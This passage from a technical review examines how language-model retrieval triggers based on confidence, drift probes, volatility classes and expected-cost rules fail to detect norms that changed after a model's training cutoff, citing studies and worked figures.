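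Their case for simple measures over elaborate methods is stronger. The simple measures needed at most about two model calls per question, while Rowen needed between 29 and 80. The five measures they examined most closely had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for FLARE. SeaKR reached 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which is worse than guessing.

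They also tested the measures on 1,659 questions from users of a commercial system, scoring the answers for usefulness from 0 to 1. Never searching scored 0.44, and always searching scored 0.74. A trigger based on average token entropy skipped 58 percent of the searches but scored 0.60. Another measure scored 0.73 but searched for 91 percent of the questions.

Dong and colleagues used a stricter comparison. A trigger that searches for half of all questions should beat a system that searches for a random half, because choosing at random takes almost no computation. They tested this with two Qwen3 models in seven settings of about 2,000 questions each, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. When retrieval was limited to an average of half a passage per question, the trigger won in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Confidence therefore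 helps to choose which questions to search for when only a small number of searches is allowed.

With a budget of one passage or more, the trigger helped substantially only when searches covered a large Wikipedia index, and only in some of those settings. Dong and colleagues explain this with two rates. The rescue rate is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without retrieval and right with it, and the harm rate is the share it gets right without retrieval and wrong with it. If the budget allows a search for every question, even a perfect trigger can beat the better of "always search" and "never search" by no more than the smaller of the two rates. For the smaller Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, five Wikipedia passages rescued 14.7 percent of answers and harmed 13.2 percent, so a trigger could gain at most 13.2 points. The actual gain was at most 5.1 points. When each question came with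 a small pool of relevant passages, the harm rate was only 3.7 percent, so skipping searches could help little.

Measuring confidence takes time too, because the model must first answer without searching. For the smaller model on TriviaQA, that first answer took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 to search Wikipedia and answer from one passage. The trigger therefore had to skip 81 percent of searches (107/132) before it saved any time. At equal speed, the trigger kept its advantage in only three of the seven settings.

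Confidence that a model states in words can fail more badly. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) had three models give an answer and a confidence score before retrieval and after each of three retrieval rounds. Chhikara then replayed the stored answers under a rule that accepted an answer if its confidence score was at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieved again. On HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 gave such high scores that the rule triggered an average of only 0.07 retrievals per question, and 42.1 percent of the accepted answers were right. With three rounds of retrieval for every question, 83.0 percent were right. The retrieved passages always included the supporting evidence, so the gap might be smaller with a real search engine.

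Chhikara also calibrated the scores, so that 0.7 meant roughly a 70 percent chance of being right before retrieval. Mistral then retrieved 2.44 times per question, and 83.1 percent of the answers it accepted were right. But it accepted an answer for only 55.7 percent of questions, so its overall accuracy was 46.3 percent. Dong and colleagues found that calibration changed none of their trigger's decisions. The two results are compatible because calibration changes the scores but keeps their order. It therefore matters when the threshold stays at 0.7, as Chhikara's did, but not when developers choose a new threshold from the data.

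### Reference answers fixed in time

The standard question sets in these evaluations have fixed reference answers. This is harmless for the many questions whose answers won't change, such as why the founder of the fashion label Versus died or whether a pear would sink in water, both from Jiang and colleagues' tests. But another of their questions is where the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games. If the team moved, the reference answer would still be the old stadium, and a model that relied on its stored knowledge would still get full marks.

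Outdated reference answers affect the triggers themselves, because developers use these test questions to choose thresholds and train classifiers. Suppose a model's stored answers match the reference answers on 90 of 100 questions, but 10 of those 90 answers have since expired. Without searching, the model scores 90, though only 80 of its answers are right today. If it searches for the 10 expired answers and finds the new ones, 90 of its answers are right today, but its score drops to 80. The test can therefore penalise a search that finds the current answer, but never penalises the trigger for skipping that search. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the search would count as a harm. A developer who tuned the threshold on these questions would get a trigger that searches less.

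Two studies are partial exceptions. Zhang and colleagues also tested their knowledge boundary model on facts that change, which they call dynamic knowledge. The commercial questions in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study came from real use, and human experts wrote the reference answers. But these were still factual questions with specific answers. Case C, about posting photographs from a child's party, has no single reference answer, so a developer would first have to decide what counts as good advice before tuning a threshold in this way.

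## Why confidence does not show whether an answer is out of date

Up-to-date reference answers would make tests of uncertainty triggers fairer, but the triggers would still have a more basic problem. A norm that changes after a model's training cutoff does not change the model, so the model's confidence stays the same.

### Two worlds with the same past

Imagine two worlds with identical histories up to a model's training cutoff. Six months after the cutoff, a professional body in the first world replaces the standard term for a disability. In the second world, it keeps the old term. Another six months later, a user in each world asks for a leaflet for families, as in case B, in exactly the same words. The model's confidence can't reveal which world the user is in, for these reasons:

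1. **Same weights.** The model learned from the same text in both worlds. Developers rarely make major updates to a model after its release, as Pęzik and colleagues note, so its weights are still the same a year later.
2. **Same input.** Neither user mentions the change, and nothing in either request depends on it.
3. **Same signal.** Token probabilities, entropy, agreement among repeated answers, internal states and stated confidence all depend only on the weights, the input and chance. Chance comes in when the system samples several answers, but the odds are the same in both worlds.
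4. **Same decision.** A trigger based on any of these signals is therefore exactly as likely to start a search in one world as in the other.

If *S* is the signal, *w* the weights and *x* the input, then

$$P(S \mid w, x, \text{changed}) = P(S \mid w, x, \text{unchanged})$$

Every such trigger has an AUROC of 0.5 for this pair of worlds. A stricter threshold could make the system search in the first world, but it would then search in the second world too.

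Confidence can still help identify which answers are more likely to be out of date. A model may learn from its training data that football clubs change coaches more often than countries change capitals, and so be less sure about coaches. Its confidence would then reflect how likely a change was, though not whether one had happened.

For many norms, even a perfect estimate of this kind would not trigger a search. Suppose a model is 97 percent sure of each of 100 established terms, that all 100 look alike in its training data, and that 5 percent of such terms change each year. A year after the cutoff, the ideal confidence in each term is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92. With a search threshold of 0.8, the system would look up none of the terms, although about five have changed. It would not start searching until nearly four years after the cutoff. With a threshold of 0.95, it would look up all 100.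 That may well be the better choice if searches take little time and computation and a wrong term does serious harm, but the confidence score still doesn't distinguish the terms that changed from the rest.

### The same limit in research on concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns that a machine-learning system relies on. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, describe two kinds. If *X* is the input and *y* the right answer, virtual drift is a change in the inputs between times *t*₁ and *t*₂:

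$$P_{t_1}(X) \neq P_{t_2}(X)$$

Real drift is a change in the right answers to the same inputs:

$$P_{t_1}(y \mid X) \neq P_{t_2}(y \mid X)$$

For a language model, virtual drift could mean that users start asking about new topics. Silent norm drift is real drift, because the request stays the same while the right answer changes.

Lukats and colleagues point out that a detector that sees only the inputs can't find real drift unless the inputs change too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why: if the inputs keep the same distribution, so does any statistic computed from them. In that paper's tests, pure real drift did not affect any of the monitoring measures. A fixed model's confidence is also computed from the input, so the same reasoning applies to it.

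Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a related result about accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows everything about the old questions and answers, and knows which questions are coming in now, can't work out a model's current accuracy without an assumption about how the right answers may have changed. A common assumption is that they haven't changed, which is false for a changed norm. Garg and colleagues also developed a method for estimating accuracy from confidence that did well on many kinds of altered or unfamiliar images, but they acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of change.

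*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) tested whether predictions of error, pooled over 10,000 images, could detect a model's failures. The pooled score had an AUROC of 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.500, no better than chance, when the images stayed the same and only their correct labels changed. The paper mainly studies a model that ranks stocks, for which a monitor that compared the rankings with actual returns reached an AUROC of 0.796.

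In this field, actual returns are called new labels. For a norm, the new label is a current statement of the norm, such as the professional body's notice, and the usual way to get one is to search. The limit is therefore a reason not to wait for the model to become unsure before retrieving.

A company that runs a model can draw on all its users' requests, not just the one being answered. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that drift can be detected without labels when the inputs and the right answers change together. After PCOS was renamed PMOS, for example, the new name probably began to appear in many users' requests. The company could notice the unfamiliar name, look it up, and then search whenever someone used the old one. This might work for renamed conditions, but it is less promising for a gradual shift in manners, which may not introduce any new words.

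### Where the premises can fail

The argument requires the two worlds to be identical up to the cutoff, and they can be even though there are early signs that many norms are about to change. Professional bodies publish drafts, campaigners write articles, and committees schedule revisions years ahead. A model can use these signs to better estimate how likely a norm is to change. But a body might adopt a draft in one world and abandon it in the other, and the training data would be the same in both, so the model could not tell from it whether the change went ahead.

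The exception is a change that was settled before the training cutoff but takes effect after it, such as a law passed in June that applies from January. Such a law will almost always take effect as planned. The model may therefore have already learned the new norm, but it lacks the information that January has come.

The input may also differ between the worlds. A user who asks for the leaflet might paste in a letter from a clinic that already uses the new term, or might have heard about the change and ask whether the old term is still acceptable. An uncertainty trigger could respond to either clue. However, requests without such clues need a trigger most, because a user who has heard about the change can also check the answer.

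A model may have learned from material newer than its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may take in knowledge differently during pretraining, continued pretraining and post-training. If the post-training examples are more recent than the pretraining text, they could include the new norm. The argument holds only if the cutoff is the date of the last material that influenced the weights, and outsiders rarely know that date.

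The argument covers only signals computed before retrieval. Once a search adds a current document to the model's input, the input differs between the two worlds, and the model's confidence may differ too. Confidence could therefore help decide whether to run a second search, but something else has to prompt the first.

### A test on officeholders, coaches, chairs and owners

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested how well confidence and related signals detect changed facts. They wrote 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something in a given year from 2010 to 2026. They took the correct answers from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put the questions to six small open models with 2 to 9 billion weights and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

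They counted a fact as changed if the correct person or owner had taken over after the model's cutoff. They then tested whether various signals could separate changed facts from unchanged ones, using only questions about years after the cutoff. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Token probability | 0.52 |
| Gap between the likeliest tokens | 0.49 |
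| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Internal-state methods for correctness or uncertainty (three) | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Probe trained on changed and unchanged facts | 0.89 |

All the signals of uncertainty or correctness were close to chance at detecting changed facts. This agrees with the two-worlds argument, but the test was also harder than deciding when to search in practice. The AUROC compares changed facts with all unchanged facts, including the majority that these models got wrong. Over the full set of questions, Llama 2 got 279 unchanged facts right and 1,741 wrong. A good uncertainty measure should be high for those wrong answers too, which pulls the AUROC for detecting change toward 0.5. The same measures might do better with a stronger model that knew most of the unchanged facts.

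Elbadry and colleagues measured an average entropy of 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for answers that named a past holder of a post that had since changed hands, and 2.93 for answers about changed facts that matched nobody on record. If a change after the cutoff can't affect confidence, these differences must come from what the model learned before the cutoff.

There are two likely reasons. Posts that changed hands after the cutoff have often changed hands before, so the training data contain several names for them, as with the famous football club in Dey and colleagues' example. Correct answers also come disproportionately from posts whose holders the model has learned well. When the model has not learned any name strongly, it spreads its probability across many and may invent one, which would explain the highest average.

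The differences in entropy were too small for entropy to be a good trigger for a search. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, 55 percent of the answers that named a past holder would have gone through without a search. The share ranged from 37 percent for Llama 3.1 to 72 percent for Qwen 2.5, though Qwen gave only 18 such answers. On average, 31 percent of the answers naming a past holder were more confident than the median correct answer. The figure would be 50 percent if confidence were unrelated to this mistake, so confidence gives some information about it.

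These two percentages also measure a slightly different mistake from the one a changed norm causes. Elbadry and colleagues call it stale recall, but by the sorting rules in their appendix it covers people who had left the post before the model's cutoff. For example, Llama 2 named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The percentages leave out a separate category, people who held the post at the cutoff and left afterward, such as Governor Wolf of Pennsylvania. That category is closer to a norm that changed after training. Its answers were correct at the cutoff, so the model may be more confident in them, and an entropy trigger may miss more of them.

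### What the drift probe detects

The last row of the table seems to contradict the two-worlds argument. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. It detected changed facts with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. They tested it on facts it hadn't been trained on. They also tested it only on years after the cutoff, because otherwise it could have gotten many answers right just from the year in the question.

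They also argue that the probe uses information separate from the model's confidence. A linear probe's weights define a direction among the model's internal states, and the cosine between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. The cosines between the drift probe and similar probes for correctness and uncertainty were at most 0.14 in absolute value. Removing ten directions linked to uncertainty changed the drift probe's AUROC by no more than 0.007. But when they used a simpler method, calculating the directions from differences between group averages, the cosine between drift and uncertainty reached 0.60 for one model. They attribute this overlap to confounding features, such as how familiar the question's subject is. Confidence and drift may therefore be related in these models, but the probe can detect drift without relying on confidence.

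The probe still cannot distinguish a world where the coach was sacked from one where the coach was not, because its score depends only on the model's internal state, which would be the same in both. Unlike the uncertainty measures, the probe was trained on labels from after the cutoff, so it could learn which kinds of post tended to have a new holder by 2026.

A probe could score well just by detecting which kinds of post change hands often. Suppose a test has 100 questions about coaches, 90 of whom have changed, and 100 about owners, 10 of whom have changed. A rule that gives every coach a high score and every owner a low one ranks the changed fact above the unchanged one in 81 percent of pairs and ties in 18 percent. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.90, about the same as the probe's average, though the rule uses no information about any particular coach or owner. Elbadry and colleagues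 did not compare their probe with a rule based only on the kind of post and the year, so it is unclear how much more the probe detects.

The researchers tried to rule out that the probe only detects clues in the question. They asked pairs of models identical questions about posts whose holders had changed between the two models' training cutoffs. Across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher drift score at least 97.5 percent of the time. Because the questions were identical, they conclude that the probe detects differences in the models' knowledge.

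But the year in the question was not equally far from each model's cutoff. The start of 2025 is more than two years after Llama 2's cutoff and about six months after Gemma 2's. Each model also had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. A probe that tracked only how far the year was past the cutoff could produce the same result. The appendix repeats the comparison without Llama 2 but keeps the same design, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Some of the questions may also have been in the probes' training data, because one comparison used 985 questions and the fifth of the data held back for testing is only about 700.

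A more decisive test would compare posts that are alike in everything the model could know. For example, researchers could pair coaches appointed in the same month at similar clubs, ask about the same year, and check whether the probe gives a higher score to the coach who has since left. If the two-worlds argument is right, the probe would do so only to the extent that there were early signs, such as a run of defeats before the cutoff.

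Another experiment by Elbadry and colleagues supports the view that the probe estimates how open to change an answer is. They strengthened a version of the drift direction inside the models while the models answered. Even on unchanged facts that the models had got right, this lowered the score of the correct name and raised the scores of past holders in three of five models. They conclude that the direction represents competition between possible holders rather than staleness in particular. Their appendix also suggests that models hold partial evidence of the newer answer for changed facts. If so, the training data included news or early signs of some of the changes.

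An estimate of this kind could still be a better trigger than entropy. The paper mentions an experiment in which retrieval triggered by the drift signal gave comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but neither the section it refers to nor the appendices report any such result. Elbadry and colleagues also say that changes in norms would need new methods of evaluation. To train a similar probe for norms, someone would first have to look up many norms to collect examples that had and hadn't changed since the cutoff.

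### Training models to admit doubt

Developers can also train a model to express more doubt. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, and used the marker to help decide when to search. The share of wrong answers that led to a search rose from 15.1 percent to 88.2 percent, far better than most uncertainty triggers achieve.

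The method depends on what counts as a wrong answer in training. The model received 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57 percent.

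Guo and colleagues scored answers against fixed benchmark keys, so an outdated key would reinforce the model's confidence in an old norm. With a newer key, the model could learn which kinds of answers tend to go out of date, but it still couldn't learn about a norm that changed after training ended.

### Disputed norms and settled ones

Norms create a further difficulty, because a model may be uncertain about a norm simply because people disagree about it. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, separate this from the model's own error. Let *p\** be the true distribution of valid answers and *p* the model's distribution. Then

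$$\text{total uncertainty} = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which is high when several answers are valid. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution, *p*, is from the true one. A search trigger should respond to the second term, but the system has access only to *p*, which, as with the two worlds, is compatible with very different truths. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any *p* there is one possible truth that the model matches perfectly and another for which its error is at least log *K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers.

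The table below uses invented figures for a question with two possible answers. Each split gives the first answer's share, then the second's.

| Norm | Model's split | Model's entropy (bits) | True split today | Model's error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled term, unchanged | 97/3 | 0.19 | 100/0 | 0.04 |
| Settled term, since replaced | 97/3 | 0.19 | 0/100 | 5.06 |
| Disputed custom, unchanged | 50/50 | 1.00 | 50/50 | 0 |

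A trigger with a threshold of 0.5 bits would start a search for the disputed custom, which the model understands exactly right, but not for the replaced term, which it gets badly wrong.

Tomov and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in factual questions. They compared pairs of questions and checked whether the one with higher semantic entropy also had the larger error. For questions with a single answer, it did in 73 to 91 percent of pairs, depending on the model. For questions with several valid answers, such as naming one essential component of a fire, the figure was only 52 to 59 percent on one set and 57 to 67 percent on another. For the most ambiguous questions, higher uncertainty on some measures went with smaller error. They estimated the true distributions from how often each answer appears in Wikipedia, so the exact figures depend on that choice.

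Two older studies suggest that models are less certain when moral questions are ambiguous. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) compared 28 models and found that most gave the commonsense answer in clear-cut scenarios but were highly uncertain in ambiguous ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found a similar difference, and in ambiguous scenarios the models' answers also changed more often with the form of the question. Neither study looked at whether the norms had changed.

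It seems likely that an uncertainty trigger would often fire for norms that are disputed but stable, and miss norms that were settled at the cutoff but have since changed. Dey and colleagues' proposed system would have this problem because it answers directly when knowledge is ample and conflict is low. An established term for a disability would meet both conditions, even if a professional body had since replaced it.

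This is an inference, since none of these studies tested changed norms. A reasonable objection is that people often argue about a norm before they change it, as doctors and patients did about the name PCOS. If disputed norms change more often than settled ones, a trigger that responds to disputes will catch some of the changes. How many it catches depends on how often disputes end in change, and in Centola and colleagues' experiment, a group about to switch looked much like one that would not. A direct test would sort norms by whether they were disputed at the training cutoff and whether they have changed since, then measure how often the trigger fires in each of the four categories.

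Case C, about photographs from a child's party, involves a disputed norm that did change. If the model's probabilities match the 60/40 split of opinion at the cutoff, its entropy is 0.97 bits, and a trigger with a threshold of 0.5 bits would start a search. But the trigger would also have started a search before opinion shifted. A newly trained model that had learned the current figure of 40 percent would have the same entropy, because a 40/60 split is as uncertain as a 60/40 one.

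## Triggers based on how often answers change

Some systems decide whether to search based on volatility, which is how often answers of a given kind change, rather than on the model's confidence. They search when the answer tends to change, as with who coaches a football club, and skip the search when it rarely does, as with the capital of a country.

A volatility trigger is no better than confidence at detecting whether a particular norm has changed, because it would also give the same result in both worlds of the earlier example. But unlike confidence, it can account for the time since the cutoff, and the chance of a change grows with each month.

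### From classes of question to a trigger

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted partly by how often their answers change. Answers to never-changing questions almost never change. Slow-changing answers typically change over several years, like the number of models Tesla sells, and fast-changing ones within a year or less, like Brad Pitt's latest film. A fourth class contains questions with false premises. Questions can move between classes. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would become fast-changing if he remarried. Vu and colleagues used the classes to test models, not to decide when to search, and their system searched for every question.

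Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, used the predicted chance that an answer had changed to decide when to search. They trained a small model on how long facts in Wikidata had lasted, so that it could assign probabilities to 13 possible durations for a new fact. They then took a question-answering model trained on answers from 2018 and gave it 322 questions to answer as of 2021, by which time about half of the answers had changed. The system searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia when the predicted chance of a change was at least 50 percent. It got 20.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 17.4 percent without searching and 19.6 percent with a search every time. Its lead of about three questions over constant searching is weak evidence of better accuracy. The reduction in searching is clearer, since the system searched for only 46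 percent of questions.

Zhang and Choi also multiplied the model's confidence by the predicted chance that its answer still held. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13, but the adjusted confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC stayed at 0.77). They acknowledge that a fact may change much earlier than expected, and that how long a type of fact typically lasts can shift. For example, the record for the world's tallest building is broken more often as technology advances.

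Unified Active Retrieval, a system that Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combines volatility with other triggers. Small classifiers read the model's internal state and make up to four decisions in order:

1. **Intent.** If the user asks for a search, the system searches.
2. **Knowledge.** If the request needs no factual knowledge, the system answers without searching.
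3. **Time.** If the answer changes over time, the system searches.
4. **Self-knowledge.** For the remaining questions, it searches only if the model doesn't know the answer.

The order of the checks matters for norms, because a request that the system classifies as needing no factual knowledge never reaches the time check. One example of such a request is to write a rap about staying positive. The system might put a request for a wedding invitation in the same category.

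On a test with equal numbers of time-sensitive and other questions, the version built on a 7-billion-parameter model made the right decision for 86.7 percent. FLARE, which relies on token probabilities, was right for 53.7 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. But the time classifier was trained on one collection of questions whose answers change, with TriviaQA questions as the stable ones, so it may have learned partly to tell the two collections apart.

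### EverGreenQA

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested volatility classifiers on more natural questions. Its dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 factual questions in seven languages. Most came from people using an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 generated another 1,449. Trained linguists labelled the users' questions as evergreen (the answer stays the same) or mutable (the answer can change). "How old is Mike Tyson?" is mutable, while a question about the division of the Roman Empire is evergreen.

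The researchers trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on 3,487 of the questions and tested it on the other 1,270. They compared it with 12 large language models, each given ten labelled examples first. The scores are weighted F1, the average of each label's F1 weighted by the number of questions with that label.

| System | Weighted F1, average over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
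| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |

The time classifier from Unified Active Retrieval scored 0.50 in English, worse than random guessing, which supports the suspicion about its training data. EG-E5 was trained on thousands of labels made under the same guidelines as the test labels, so part of its lead may come from learning the linguists' conventions.

Uncertainty was a poor substitute for these labels. On a balanced sample of 400 questions, the correlation between changeability and two uncertainty measures ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 across 11 open models. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation. *MuLan* (2024) similarly found that models assign lower probabilities to their answers about changeable facts than about fixed ones. Uncertainty partly reflects changeability, but a trigger based on it would miss many changeable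 questions.

Pletenev and colleagues also tested whether adding a changeability score from EG-E5 to uncertainty measures would better separate Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones. They combined the score with each of five measures on six standard question sets. The published AUROCs rose in 17 of the 30 combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in six. The largest rise was from 0.56 to 0.70 and the largest fall from 0.64 to 0.55. Used alone, the score had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52, which is about chance. They emphasise that the best method used the score in 16 of 18 comparisons, but six of the 11 methods in each comparison used it.

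The score had little chance to help on these question sets because the classifier labeled only about a tenth of the questions as mutable, and the reference answers were fixed.

The researchers entered the 400 questions into the web interface of GPT-4o, which can search without being told to, and recorded whether it searched. Its searches had a correlation of at least 0.66 with changeability, using either the linguists' labels or EG-E5's predictions, but no more than 0.36 with any uncertainty measure. However, the uncertainty scores came from other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty may still have affected when it searched.

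GPT-4o may also have been following instructions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, extracted from the related model GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt lists frequently changing information as a reason to search, with news, weather, prices, sports, policies and releases as examples. "Policies" would cover some written norms, but none of these examples suggests etiquette or the accepted name for a disability.

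### Estimating a rate of change

The label "mutable" covers both answers that last a week and answers that last a decade. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". The best of six models chose the right class for 52 percent of questions and came within one class for 79 percent. Another language model assigned the labels, and human judges agreed with 76 percent of them in a sample of 240, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels.

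They also labelled whether the rate depends on circumstances, which it did for 28 percent of questions. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. When Piryani and colleagues gave the best model two different contexts for the same question, it chose the right class for both in only 14.8 percent of cases. This weakness would matter for norms too, because the term for a disability may be stable for decades and then become much more likely to change once a professional body opens a consultation.

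Another approach is to measure how often web pages change. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, wanted to know how long a system can reuse a stored answer before searching again. They fetched the same pages several times over a week. For each class of question, they estimated a half-life, the time by which half of the pages would have changed. The half-life was 3 hours for the "fast" class, 16 days for "slow" and 22 days for "timeless".

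The three-week figure for timeless facts is misleading because the measure counted any edit to a page's main text. An AI judge found that only 34.3 percent of a sample of detected changes affected the answer. For norms, the opposite mistake is also likely, because an old page of etiquette advice can stay the same for years while manners change. How often pages change is therefore a poor guide to how often norms change.

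### The expected-cost rule

Given a rate, a developer can weigh the risk of an outdated answer against the cost of a search. Suppose that norms of some kind change at a constant rate of *r* per year and that *t* years have passed since the model's training cutoff. The chance that a given norm has changed is then

$$1 - e^{-rt}$$

Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer, *q* the chance that a search would find the change, and *c* the cost of searching, in the same units as *L*. The system should search if

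$$(1 - e^{-rt})\, q L > c$$

The left side is the loss that a search is expected to prevent. The table uses invented figures: *L* = 10, *c* = 0.5, *q* = 1 and *r* = 0.05, which means that about one norm in twenty changes each year.

| Time since cutoff | Chance of change | Expected loss | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5% | 0.25 | No |
| 1 year | 4.9% | 0.49 | No |
| 18 months | 7.2% | 0.72 | Yes |
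| 3 years | 13.9% | 1.39 | Yes |

The rule starts to trigger searches when

$$t = -\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 - \frac{c}{qL}\right)$$

which is just over a year here. At the same rate, the confidence threshold of 0.8 in the earlier example would not have led to a search for nearly four years. The expected-cost rule acts sooner because it depends on what a mistake costs, and it can act sooner still. If a search cost only 0.05, it would be worthwhile about five weeks after the cutoff.

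Similar rules have worked in related settings. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents weigh the benefit of asking their user a question against the trouble it would cause. Across four kinds of task, this approach did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

Estimating the benefit of a search seems to matter more than estimating its cost. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) compared selective searching with the better of "always search" and "never search" when each token had a price. Estimating the benefit separately for each question added 2.48 points of utility. Estimating only the cost for each question added 0.68, with an interval that included zero. When tokens were free, selective searching had no advantage over always searching. If the result for priced tokens holds for norms, developers should put their effort into *r*, *q* and *L*.

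The rule ignores errors the model already made at its cutoff and the harm a bad search result can do. It also requires today's date, which a model may not know.

A search result can also go out of date. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) applies the same formula to the time between a decision and its use. The chance that the information still holds after a delay of *t* is at most *e*^(−*rt*), however fresh it was to begin with. With *r* = 0.05, a leaflet that was correct when the model wrote it has about a 14 percent chance of containing an outdated term after three years in a clinic's waiting room.

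### Where norms break the assumptions

Nobody appears to have built a dataset of norms labelled by how often they change. Every question in EverGreenQA is factual, and Vu and colleagues removed questions from FreshQA that they considered too controversial. Elbadry and colleagues chose to study officeholders, coaches, chairs and owners partly because the people in these positions change often. A classifier trained on such data may learn that answers to questions about people and prices change often without learning anything about manners or terminology.

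The labelling rules could also mislead a classifier. Pletenev and colleagues treated most facts that had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years as established, so the name "polycystic ovary syndrome" would probably have counted as evergreen until it changed.

Two of the questions that EG-E5 misclassified are close to normative. It labeled "Which tea is the healthiest?" as evergreen, although health advice changes, and did the same with a question about using maternity capital, a Russian state benefit, to build a house, where the answer depends on current law. These are only two examples, but in both the classifier treated a recommendation or a rule as a permanent fact. The keyword rule in *PACE* (2026), a system for answering customers' questions, relies on a similar assumption. The paper gives "what is the warranty policy" as an example of a stable question and classes a question about today's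 discounts as volatile.

A norm that seems timeless gets a rate near zero, so the expected-cost rule almost never triggers a search. With *r* = 0.001 and the other figures as before, the first search would come 51 years after the cutoff. Developers can avoid this by setting a minimum rate. Suppose none of 20 comparable terms changed over ten years, or 200 term-years. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the rate at about 3/200, or 0.015 a year, with 95 percent confidence. With that limit as the minimum rate, the system would start searching after about three and a half years. Even this may be too late, because the rule of thumb assumes that terms change independently, but norms can change in waves, as software terms did in 2020 and 2021.

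The constant rate is a problem when norms change abruptly. If a committee reviews a term every ten years and changes it half of the time, the long-run rate is 0.05 a year, as in the table. But if the next review falls three months after a model's cutoff, the chance of a change within six months of the cutoff is 50 percent, not 2.5 percent, and the expected loss is 5, not 0.25. If the last review was just before the cutoff, the chance stays near zero for almost ten years, but the rule still triggers needless searches from the second year on. For norms with scheduled reviews, the review date is therefore far more useful than an average rate. Zhang and Choi suggest modelling regular intervals as future work.

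Age may affect the rate too. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, studied how long values lasted in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. The analysis used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a value survives to age *a* is

$$S(a) = e^{-(a/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *τ* sets the timescale. The rate of change is constant if *κ* = 1 and falls with age if *κ* is below 1. *κ* was below 1 for every group of Wikipedia values and for nine of the ten groups of medical values. If we invent values of *τ* = 20 years and *κ* = 0.5, a two-year-old norm has a 6.9 percent chance of changing in the next year, and a 50-year-old norm has a 1.6 percent chance.

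A group that mixes volatile and stable values will show a falling rate of change even if the rate for each value is constant, because the volatile ones drop out first. It would therefore be risky to conclude from a falling rate that old norms are safe. People may also push to change a norm because it is old, as they did with the name PCOS once doctors understood the condition better. Karhade gives a reason not to use a single rate for everything, since discounting all facts by age at the same rate performed 18 times worse than ignoring age.

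### The rule applied to the three cases

In all three cases, the user writes to the model a year after its cutoff. In case A, the user asks for the current term for a disability. "Current" is an obvious keyword for triggering a search, so even a simple volatility trigger would probably catch the change. Without that word, the question looks much like the one about the warranty policy.

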